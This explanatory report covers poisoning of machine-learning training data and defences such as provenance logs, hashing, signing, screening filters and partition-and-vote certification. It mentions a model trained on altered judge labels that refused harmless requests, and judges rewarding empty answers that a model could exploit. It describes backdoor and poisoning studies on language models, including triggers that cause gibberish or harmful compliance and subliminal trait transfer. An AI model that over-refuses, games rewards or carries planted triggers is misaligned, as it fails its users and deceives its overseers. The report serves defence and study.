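Developers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. With DPO, poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough to make the smallest model comply every time. An operator who assesses each stage separately could therefore underestimate the risk from the whole process. The same poisoning rate can also have very different effects depending on the training method.

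A judge with an altered guide can also pass its criterion on to models trained on its labels. Ding and colleagues used their judge to label comparisons under the old and the new guide, then trained language models on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). Another judge compared the resulting models on target cases and chose the model trained under the new guide in only 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. In one example, the new guide treated refusal as the safest response, and the model trained on the resulting labels refused harmless requests.

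If someone rewords a grading guide to make the judge produce false labels, those labels become poisoned training data for the next model. Restoring the old guide would correct the judge but not the models already trained on those labels. If a log linked each label to a version of the guide, the operator could find the labels made with the altered guide.

Unexpected rewards do not always indicate poisoning. Al Masoud and colleagues report that judge models have approved answers with no real content, such as a single punctuation mark, in up to 80% of cases. A model in training could learn to exploit this weakness even if nobody had tampered with any data.

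### What 250 documents can do

Most judges and reward models start as general language models whose initial training, called pretraining, uses web text that their operators usually had no part in collecting. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining.

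The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They then compared each model's output on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger.

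The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack.

This result does not show that so few documents could shift a subtle judgment. Gibberish after a trigger is conspicuous, and a rare trigger hardly occurs in clean text, so adding clean text provides few examples that contradict the behaviour. By contrast, many ordinary examples affect how strictly an exam board's judge treats a vague answer. In the lender's model, getting newly self-employed applicants accepted takes 101 flipped labels if the data contain 1,000 records of such applicants, but 2,001 if they contain 20,000 with the same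 default rate. Whether large language models follow this pattern for judgments is unknown, but the 250-document experiment gives no reason to assume that they don't.

Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours on a smaller scale. They continued training an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned two others to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. All these behaviours depended on a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant or a judge.

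Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

*PoisonForge* (2026) comes closer to testing a subtle change. It measured whether fine-tuned models would mention an entity of the attacker's choice when doing a particular kind of task. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the mention in 38.8% of cases on average across 12 models. The most vulnerable combination of model and attack reached 91.5%, and the models behaved normally on other tasks. But an inserted name is easy to detect, and the study did not measure whether poisoning makes a model a stricter or more lenient judge. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, vary the amount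 of clean data, and compare the judge's scores on ordinary answers with those of trusted human graders.

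## Recording and checking where training data comes from

A false record cannot change a model until it gets into the training data, so an operator has to know who can put records there. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who supplied or labelled it, and what anyone has done to it since. An operator that starts looking for this information after an incident may find that nobody kept it. For the lender, the work has six steps:

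1. List every source of records (applicants, brokers and the credit bureau) and every source of labels (the servicing firm).
2. For each source, write down who can add, change or delete entries, including the supplier's staff, the lender's own administrators and any program that cleans the data.
3. Give each incoming batch an identity, an arrival time, a named supplier and a processing history that lists later changes, such as dropped duplicates.
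4. Store a cryptographic hash of each file, together with the supplier's signature.
5. Freeze the exact snapshot of the data used for each model version, and keep it where nobody can overwrite it. Investigators will need it if the model later goes wrong.
6. Check every hash and signature again immediately before training, and stop if any check fails.

A list that names the servicing firm but not the people who type in outcomes would miss the employee who can change 101 labels.

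The NSA's guidance covers most of these steps. It recommends a signed ledger that people can only add to, so that nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and lasting changes should be recorded as new entries. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database. The NSA accepts that operators sometimes have to delete old material. A lender that erases a borrower's data can still log when and why it did so.

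### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length checksum, called a digest, that is designed to be hard to forge. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Its digest of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and its digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If a file's digest today matches the one stored last month, every byte of the file is the same.

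Older hash functions such as MD5 protect less well against deliberate tampering. The image collection used in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) comes with a list of MD5 digests, which can detect accidental damage. But researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, so a dishonest supplier could prepare such a pair and later swap one for the other.

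A stored digest is no help if the attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer computes it from the digest using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate links the public key to a named person or organisation. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner.

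Some tools use a simpler method in which sender and recipient share one secret key. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that offers this method as an option for checking model files before loading them, and reports the method's limits. Anyone who holds the key can authenticate a replacement file, so the method cannot show whether the supplier or the lender made a change. An attacker can also present an old file with its authentication code, which is still valid. The same attack works against ordinary signatures unless the signed material includes a batch number and date that the recipient checks.

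CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats each signed statement as a claim by a named party. The claim may be that a file has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that a model reached a certain test score. The signature shows who made the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient can trust that party less. The NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, signed details of a media file's origin and edits. These credentials help people judge whether a file is authentic, but cannot establish that its content is true.

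Files with different digests can also produce identical training data. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined a dataset of Android apps converted into images for training malware detectors. The dataset's creators had removed apps with repeated file hashes, and the audit found no repeats, but 16.6% of the images were exact duplicates because different app files can contain the same program code. The lender should therefore hash both the files as they arrive and the finished table on which the model trains.

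### A monthly batch at the lender

In early October, the lender receives three files for September. It lists them in a manifest, a record of each file in a batch and its digest (invented and shortened here).

| File | Supplier | Rows | Digest | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Online form and brokers | 10,000 | 7be1…04d2 | Lender's applications manager |
| Credit histories | Credit bureau | 10,000 | 51d0…9ae8 | Credit bureau |
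| Loan outcomes | Servicing firm | 2,040 | c29f…31a7 | Servicing firm |

The manifest also contains the batch number, the arrival times, the processing history and the digest of the August manifest. The lender's data manager signs the whole manifest. Because each manifest includes the digest of the one before, nobody can remove or replace a past month's manifest without breaking the chain. The outcomes file holds 2,000 new outcomes and 40 corrections to outcomes the firm reported earlier.

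A few days later, an intruder with access to the lender's storage changes ten outcomes from "defaulted" to "repaid". Before training, the lender's program recomputes the file's digest, gets 08e4…77b0 instead of c29f…31a7, and stops. If the intruder had also written the new digest into the manifest, the data manager's signature would no longer match, and the servicing firm's own signature would fail too. After the program stops, the lender can request a fresh copy and compare the two files line by line to find the ten altered rows.

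A hash mismatch does not show which rows changed, but a Merkle tree can narrow the search. It splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that uses these trees to check models. The paper argues for checking files before every use because insiders can access them in storage, and cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

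CoSAI advises producers to sign files as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with a file between its creation and its signature. If the servicing firm exports the outcomes on Monday and signs them on Friday, the signature will be valid even if someone changed the file in between.

### A clerk's false labels

Suppose a clerk at the servicing firm changes ten outcomes from "defaulted" to "repaid" in the firm's database before the export. The firm signs the file in good faith, and the changes reach the lender among the 40 corrections. All the digests match and the signatures are valid, and the lender trains its model on ten false labels. A longer key or a better hash function would not help, because nothing changed after the firm signed. A mail provider has the same problem when a genuine user reports spam as "not spam".

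A label history can expose the clerk. It gains a new line whenever someone enters or changes a label, and keeps the old lines. These are the entries for two of the ten loans:

| Loan | Time | Changed by | Previous value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | 3 March, 02:00 | Payment system | None | Defaulted |
| 48213 | 28 September, 18:41 | Clerk 17 | Defaulted | Repaid |
| 51977 | 11 May, 02:00 | Payment system | None | Defaulted |
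| 51977 | 28 September, 18:43 | Clerk 17 | Defaulted | Repaid |

The previous value shows that someone overruled the payment system, and in which direction. The user number connects all ten changes to one clerk, and the times show that the clerk made them in a single session two days before the export. All ten borrowers were newly self-employed, a group that accounts for 4% of the defaults in the lender's data. Ten defaults chosen at random would include 0.4 such borrowers on average.

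The clerk may have been working through a list of late payments from that group, so the pattern still doesn't prove fraud. An auditor should look for the payments in the bank records.

Lenders often receive only the final labels. A lender can then recover the previous values by comparing the new file with the previous month's frozen snapshot. It would find the ten changes but could trace them only to the servicing firm, so its contract with that firm should require a user number and a time for every correction.

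The history has three weak points. If a clerk enters a false outcome at the start, there is no previous value to compare it with, and only an outside source, such as bank records, or a statistical filter can reveal the problem. If several clerks share a login, the user number doesn't show which of them made the entry. If clerks can edit the history, they can hide their changes, so it should be kept in a signed ledger that people can only add to.

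### Web data that changes after listing

Some large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different content.

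Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. By spending $1,000 on expired domains, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For two of them, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%. The attacker could not have changed the captions, because they are stored in the dataset's list of image links. The researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

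The publisher can fix this by adding a hash of each image to the list. The user's download program then discards any image that does not match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets came with SHA-256 hashes, and the most common download program gained an option to check them.

But a hash check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but attackers can craft images that fool them. A hash also can't detect changes made before it was computed, so if a publisher adds hashes years after compiling the list, images that have already been replaced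 will pass.

Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes before 2023, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. In 2025, the NSA was still recommending that publishers provide hashes and that users check them. None of the works discussed here measures how many users now check them.

Hashes do not help if the content was already false when the publisher copied it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot program would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could make a false edit shortly before that, and the snapshot would preserve it even if a volunteer soon removed it from the website. Without making any such edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of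 English articles, not counting bans and limits on editing. They proposed holding the snapshot back and applying later corrections from trusted moderators. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

The lender can largely avoid these problems because its records do not come from the web. The exam board cannot avoid them, because its judge started as a general language model trained on web text. The NSA advises buyers like the exam board to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, but this does not cover poisoning that the developer failed to notice.

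### Data written by another model

Operators also train models on text that other models have written. The exam board might ask a language model for 10,000 sample answers. That model is then a supplier of training data, and its answers can pass on more than a person could detect by reading them.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other settings in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of them. The student never saw the instruction or the animal's name. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers that named it rose from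 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt (general instructions placed before each request). With a prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In the wolf experiment, it largely disappeared when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. It also vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added parameters. They concluded that it was a fragile side effect of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires teacher and student to have started from the same initial parameters.

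Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both claims. In a small model with 160 million parameters, a preference passed to the student even when all of the student's parameters were trained. Preferences also passed between models with different initial parameters, training text, sizes or designs, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different designs, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

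Filtering the text may not remove the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models, so an inspector reading the records one by one would have found nothing wrong. In another family, it preserved only 5% to 36%. In a second type of experiment, the student model generated all the training text itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word or word part, but the student still acquired the preference.

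*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when a trait reached the first student, it weakened only slowly in later models trained on each other's output. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss the related ones.

Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, and none tests whether a lending or grading criterion would transfer in the same way. They affect what an operator should record about model-generated data but do not justify banning it. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, the trait was visible only in the teacher's instruction, which was not in the training data. For each generated batch, the exam board should therefore keep the full instructions, the model's name and version, the model it was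 derived from, and any filters applied. It should also list models that only scored text or supplied probabilities.

### Guidance, tools and cost

The NSA's guidance covers the data itself, but the most developed signing tools were built for finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) standard for signing models in June 2025. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that such tools list every file of a model with its hash in a manifest, which can also include information about the training data. CoSAI expects the same approach to work for datasets once the software exists.

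A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, which include information about the models and datasets a system uses, according to CyberScoop. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects that it may become a reference point for contracts and procurement (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

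| Tool or guidance | Main use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance (May 2025) | Tells operators how to track, sign and check data | Whether a genuine supplier's data is true |
| OpenSSF model signing (2025) | Shows that a model's files have not changed since signing | Whether the training data was poisoned |
| G7 list for AI (May 2026) | Tells buyers which models and datasets a system contains | Whether the list is complete and the data sound |

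If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, buyers with such lists can find out which of their systems used it.

Evidence on adoption comes mostly from the organisations that promote these tools. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle platform have integrated the signing standard. Both sources describe signing models, not datasets, and neither gives the number of users who check the signatures.

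Hashing and signing training data takes little computing time for an operator like the lender. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of 8.6 gigabytes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing 100,000 loan records of two kilobytes each would take less than a second. Signing took about nine milliseconds on a graphics processor. For very large files, hashing on a graphics processor was up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. Their system can also keep a separate running digest for each supplier when a training program shuffles records from several sources together.

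The organisational work probably costs more, though none of these works estimates the cost. The servicing firm has to protect its private key, give every clerk a separate login and keep the label history. A small supplier may refuse to do this, but the lender can still hash its files on arrival. The lender can later check whether the files have changed since it received them, although the hashes won't reveal tampering in transit.

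## Screening records before training

Signatures and label histories show who supplied a record, but a properly signed record can still have a false label. Operators can screen for such records before training by checking each record's source, content or effect on a model. The checks that need the least computation only count what each source sent, while those that need the most require the operator to train hundreds of models.

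### Limits on what one source can contribute

An operator can apply a contribution limit without knowing whether any record is true. The operator counts the training records from each user, address, broker or clerk, sets a maximum, and leaves out the excess or gives it less weight. Bursztein advises operators to ensure that no small group of users or IP addresses supplies a large fraction of the data. He also warns against giving too much weight to mistakes that users report, and suggests weights that fall as a user sends more examples. If a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, then 1,000 reports from one account together count as much as about 7.5 full-weight reports.

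But 1,000 accounts that send one report each still have a total weight of 1,000. According to Bursztein, rate limits have encouraged attackers to create fake accounts and helped build a black market in accounts and IP addresses. A per-account limit therefore makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it.

The lender should also limit label changes within each group. The 101 flipped labels that change its decisions about the newly self-employed are 10% of that group's records but only 0.1% of all records. A limit of 1% of all records per clerk would allow 1,000 changes, far more than the 101 needed. If each clerk needed a colleague's approval to change more than five outcomes a month in any one group, a clerk working alone would need 21 months to flip all 101 labels.

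Limits also exclude honest data. A broker that specialises in freelancers might supply 400 of the group's 1,000 records, and a limit of 100 would remove 300 of them. The lender should hold the excess for review rather than delete it, since a broker may supply many records because it serves people whom other brokers turn away.

### Duplicates and bursts

To find mass-produced records, the operator looks for copies and near-copies, then compares each source's hourly or daily record count with its usual count. These checks suit cases like the ransomware samples on the virus-sharing platform or the ten corrections one clerk made in a single session. They miss an attacker who varies the records and spreads them over months. They also flag legitimate month-end imports and the rush of applications after an advertisement.

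Removing duplicates can change a decision criterion. Suppose ten applicants have identical values in every field, and eight repaid while two defaulted. A program that keeps one copy of each distinct combination of field values and label leaves one "repaid" record and one "defaulted" record, so the predicted risk rises from 20% to 50%. The lender should look for repeated loan numbers instead of repeated field values.

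### Labels that look wrong, and labels checked again

A neighbour check compares each record with the records most similar to it, and flags the record if most of those have a different label. This works well when similar cases nearly always have the same label, as with handwritten digits. It works badly for the lender because only 5% of its loans default, so almost every genuine default has a different label from most of its neighbours. If the lender deleted all of these defaults, its model would predict almost no risk for anyone. The 101 records with flipped labels would pass the check, because they are now labelled "repaid" like most of their neighbours.

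Independent relabelling takes more work, because a person has to establish the right answer again. The lender draws records at random, hides their labels, and asks someone outside the servicing firm to work out the outcomes from bank records. A sample of 1,000 from all 100,000 records would contain about one of the 101 flipped labels, and 36% of such samples would contain none. If 1% of labels are wrong through honest error, the sample would also contain about ten honest errors, so a single flipped label would not stand out.

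A sample of 50 newly self-employed borrowers would contain about five flipped labels, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%. Small samples from many groups are therefore more useful than one large sample, although they miss an attack on a group that the lender did not think to sample. Relabelling need not discard any honest data, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a restructured loan counts as a default. The lender needs a written rule for such cases so that it does not mistake these disagreements for tampering.

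### Filters for unusual records

An outlier filter measures how far each record lies from the centre of the data, or from the centre of the records with the same label, and removes the most distant ones. It catches crude fabrications, such as a very high income combined with an impossible age. A filter that uses only the inputs cannot detect flipped labels.

Some false records are not outliers. In Beta Poisoning, an attack that Cinà and colleagues proposed in 2021, the attacker blends genuine records of one class into new records near that class's centre and gives them the other class's label. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed that these blends lie unusually close together. They designed four checks and tested them on pairs of classes from three image collections, with a poisoning rate of 20% in the main tests. Each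 cell of the table gives the share of poisoned images that the check caught, then the share of its flags that were correct.

| What the check flags | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-100 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records very close to their neighbours | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Records whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label from a wider circle of neighbours | 100% / 54.5% | 98.0% / 61.9% | 95.0% / 39.3% |
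| The cluster of records nearest the other class's centre | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95.2% | 98.3% / 100% |
| Records within a set distance of the other class's centre | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% |

Based on its results, the second check wrongly flagged roughly 20%, 12% and 29% of the unpoisoned images in the three collections. Many of these images lay near the boundary between the classes or in regions with few other images.

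The perfect scores come from settings that Gulciftci and Gursoy chose to give each check its best accuracy. An operator who does not know which records are false cannot choose settings this way. The last two checks also require the operator to know which class the attacker imitated. Gulciftci and Gursoy left other kinds of poisoning, and attacks designed to evade these checks, to future work. They expect the first check to work less well on densely packed data. Loan records are often densely packed because many honest applicants have similar incomes and debts.

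None of these tests used tables of people or payments, so a lender has to measure a filter's performance on its own data. It can add known false labels to a copy of the data, run the filter, and count how many false labels the filter catches and how many honest records it flags. False flags matter a great deal when poisoning is rare. A filter that caught all 101 false labels and flagged only 1% of honest records would flag about 1,100 records, only 9% of them correctly.

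### Why rare groups look like errors

Filters usually divide each field by its standard deviation, so that a field with large values, such as income, does not dominate the distances. This makes the members of small groups look extreme. If a yes-or-no field marks a group that makes up a share p of the records, each member lies

√((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the field's average. The distance is 1 for half the records, 3 for a tenth, and almost 10 for the newly self-employed, who make up 1%.

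Suppose the lender removes the most distant 1% of the records with each label, and the other fields add little to the distance. The newly self-employed account for 800 of the 95,000 "repaid" records, and all 800 are among the 950 that the filter removes. They also account for 200 of the 5,000 "defaulted" records, but the filter removes only 50 of those. The group is left with 150 records, all defaults, and its predicted risk rises from 20% to 100%, although every label was correct.

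The effect would be weaker if other fields contributed more to the distance, but its direction would be the same. A group that defaults more often than average is rarer among the "repaid" records than among the "defaulted" ones, so such a filter tends to remove its repayments first. The filter tends to remove defaults first for a group that defaults less often than average, so it exaggerates existing differences between groups.

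Before removing anything, the lender should count the flagged records by group and label, and calculate each group's default rate with and without them. If a group's rate changes noticeably, a person should examine the records. The lender should also list the filter in the data's processing history, because the filter can change a decision criterion as much as a set of false labels can.

### Rejecting records that make the model worse

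A more expensive test measures what a record does to the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed one such test, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), along with their attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It has four steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the filter's initial mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate message.
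3. Count how many test messages each filter classifies correctly, and repeat with five different draws.
4. Reject the candidate if it makes the results much worse on average.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. It caught every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary ones. Each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for any ordinary spam message. This is a promising result from a small experiment. With no false alarms in 120 messages, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%, and the researchers suggested that a threshold could separate the two kinds of message after they had seen the gap between them.

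RONI failed against attacks on a single future message. An attack on one competitor's bid hardly changes how the filter classifies other mail, so the test messages do not reveal it. The lender would have the same problem, because each flipped label lowers the group's predicted risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so testing one record at a time finds nothing. Smaller training sets give each record more influence, but 20 randomly chosen loans usually include no newly self-employed borrower.

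The lender can instead test all the records from one source together. Without the 101 loans whose outcomes the clerk changed, the group has 99 defaults among 899 records, or 11%, and the model refuses the group again. Accuracy is the wrong measure for this test, because the false labels raise it slightly and the batch would pass. A limit of 10% makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer. If each lost customer costs one unit, refusing 100 newly self-employed applicants costs 80 units and accepting them costs 180 units in defaults, so a test based on cost would reject the batch.

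RONI also discards honest records that contradict the trusted cases. If a recession raises a group's default rate, training on the new defaults will make predictions worse on cases from before the recession, so a strict test will exclude those defaults. The trusted cases therefore have to be recent. They also have to be separate from the reference set, because the lender cannot test a model fairly on cases it used to choose the training data.

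Nelson and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from records that got through screening. They trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used the other half to set new thresholds. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure" when attack messages made up 1% of the mail.

### Many models and a vote

Partition-and-vote training limits how many models a false record can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assign each record to one of k separate parts by a calculation on the record's own content, so that an attacker cannot move other people's records between parts. They train one model on each part, and the models then vote on every new case. Adding or removing one record changes one part and so at most one vote. The decision therefore stays the same for up to

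⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

added or removed records. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 600 to 400. If 99 poisoned records each change one model's vote, the result is 501 to 499 and the decision does not change. With 100 such records, the vote is tied at 500. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not cause models trained on clean data to misclassify inputs.

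The vote tolerates 99 poisoned records only if each one is used to train only one model. An altered record counts as two changes because its new content may put it in a different part of the data, so the vote tolerates only 49 altered records. A record with a flipped label also counts twice unless the operator ignores labels when dividing the data.

Linked records can cause a similar problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of connected records and shows that how an operator divides them determines how many parts one poisoned item can affect. For example, if the lender adds each broker's past default rate to all of that broker's applications, one false outcome can affect hundreds of models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seeds. A vote can then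 change only if the data change.

### What the vote costs

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The third column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly. The training times are Levine and Feizi's times per model multiplied by the number of models. An operator with several processors can train many models at once.

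| Images | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy | Training time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 records | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 records | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 records | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 records | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None (accuracy is below half) | 44.5% | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels only | 1,000 | 392 labels | 89.0% | 5.5 hours, plus shared training |

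The last row is much better because it assumes that attackers can change only labels, so all 1,000 models can share what a program has learned from the full set of unlabelled images. After training, the operator also has to run every model on each new case.

Splitting the lender's records into 1,000 parts would be a mistake. Each part would have about 100 records, including on average one newly self-employed borrower. About 82% of the parts would contain no default by such a borrower, and the models trained on those parts would accept the group. The vote would be about 820 to 180 in favour of accepting these borrowers, although 20% of them default, and the guarantee would protect this wrong decision against up to 319 added or removed records.

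*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the general limit. If a model needs n clean records to learn how to decide a case, the number of poisoned records any method can tolerate in a dataset of N records grows only in proportion to N/n. If the lender needs 100 of the group's records for a usable estimate, each part must contain 10,000 records, so there can be only ten parts.

When the training data is split into ten parts, each part has about 100 of the group's records, including 20 defaults, and all ten models refuse the group. If a tie counts as a refusal, the formula guarantees the decision against only five changes, because it is based on the worst case, in which changing one record is enough to change any model's vote. An attacker actually needs 11 flips to bring one model's estimate below 10%, and 66 to change the votes of six models. The lender's original single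 model takes 101 flips, so the vote makes the attack easier here.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found the same pattern in experiments. They calculated how many label flips each model in a vote could withstand instead of assuming that one flip was enough to change its vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote withstood a median of 219 flips when the training data was split into ten parts, and 173 when it was split into 1,000. On MNIST, it withstood 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. They also found that single models kept a higher guaranteed accuracy than votes among models of the same kind.

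These results depend on the kind of model. Most come from a mathematical model of infinitely wide neural networks, which only approximates real ones, and the figures above come from models with strong penalties that limit the influence of individual labels. With weak penalties, using more parts helped. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is higher than either newer figure. An operator should therefore not assume that a vote is safer than a single model, or that 1,000 parts are better than ten.

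Later methods change how the models' training data overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the dataset to train several models. Bagging trains each model on a random sample, and its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out that all these methods assume poisoned records are a small share of the dataset.

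A vote can still help in practice when the guarantee no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a small language model trained on human preference comparisons, 10% of which an attacker had manipulated. Attacks concerning chosen subjects such as Starbucks and Tesla succeeded 9% to 49% of the time against a single model, but only 0% to 6% of the time when 20 models voted on each word or part of a word. Twenty votes can guarantee a result against at most ten changes, so the lower rate is a measurement against one known attack, not a proof.

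### Proofs for trees and linear models

Other methods test whether a particular decision could depend on poisoned records. The direct approach is to remove each possible set of suspect records in turn and retrain the model. With 1,000 records, up to ten of them poisoned, this would take about 10²³ training runs.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* presents Antidote, a tool that avoids this by calculating with ranges. A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions and gives each case the most common label among the training records with the same answers. Suppose nine training records reach one end of the tree, seven labelled white and two labelled black. If up to two of the nine are false additions, the true share of white records is between 5/7 and 1, so white is still the majority. Antidote calculates such ranges through the whole tree and accounts for every question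 that the training program might have chosen without the false records.

The researchers trained a decision tree with at most two successive tests to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 images. For 38 of 100 test digits, Antidote proved that 64 false additions to the training data could not have changed the decision. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average. At that speed, checking the lender's 10,000 monthly applications would take three months on a single processor core, so the method is better suited to checking disputed decisions.

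The other 62 decisions may still be safe, because the ranges are wider than necessary and the tool can run out of time or memory. Deeper trees and more false records make proofs harder, and the researchers tested no tree with more than four questions in a row. According to the paper, later work extends the method to altered and deleted records and shows that poisoning can affect people of different ethnicities unequally.

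For linear models, Gupta and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the number of label flips needed. The sufficient numbers given earlier are upper bounds. To get the lower bound, they divided the data into parts, found the exact minimum number of flips for each part, and added up the results. On the loan data, the average lower bound was 111 flips, compared with an upper bound of 3,548. On the census data, the average was 87, but the bound was zero for most cases and above 500 for only 5%. For text, the average was 560 flips in one version of a dataset about emotions, but zero in another version and for essay scores. Each calculation took less than four minutes on average.

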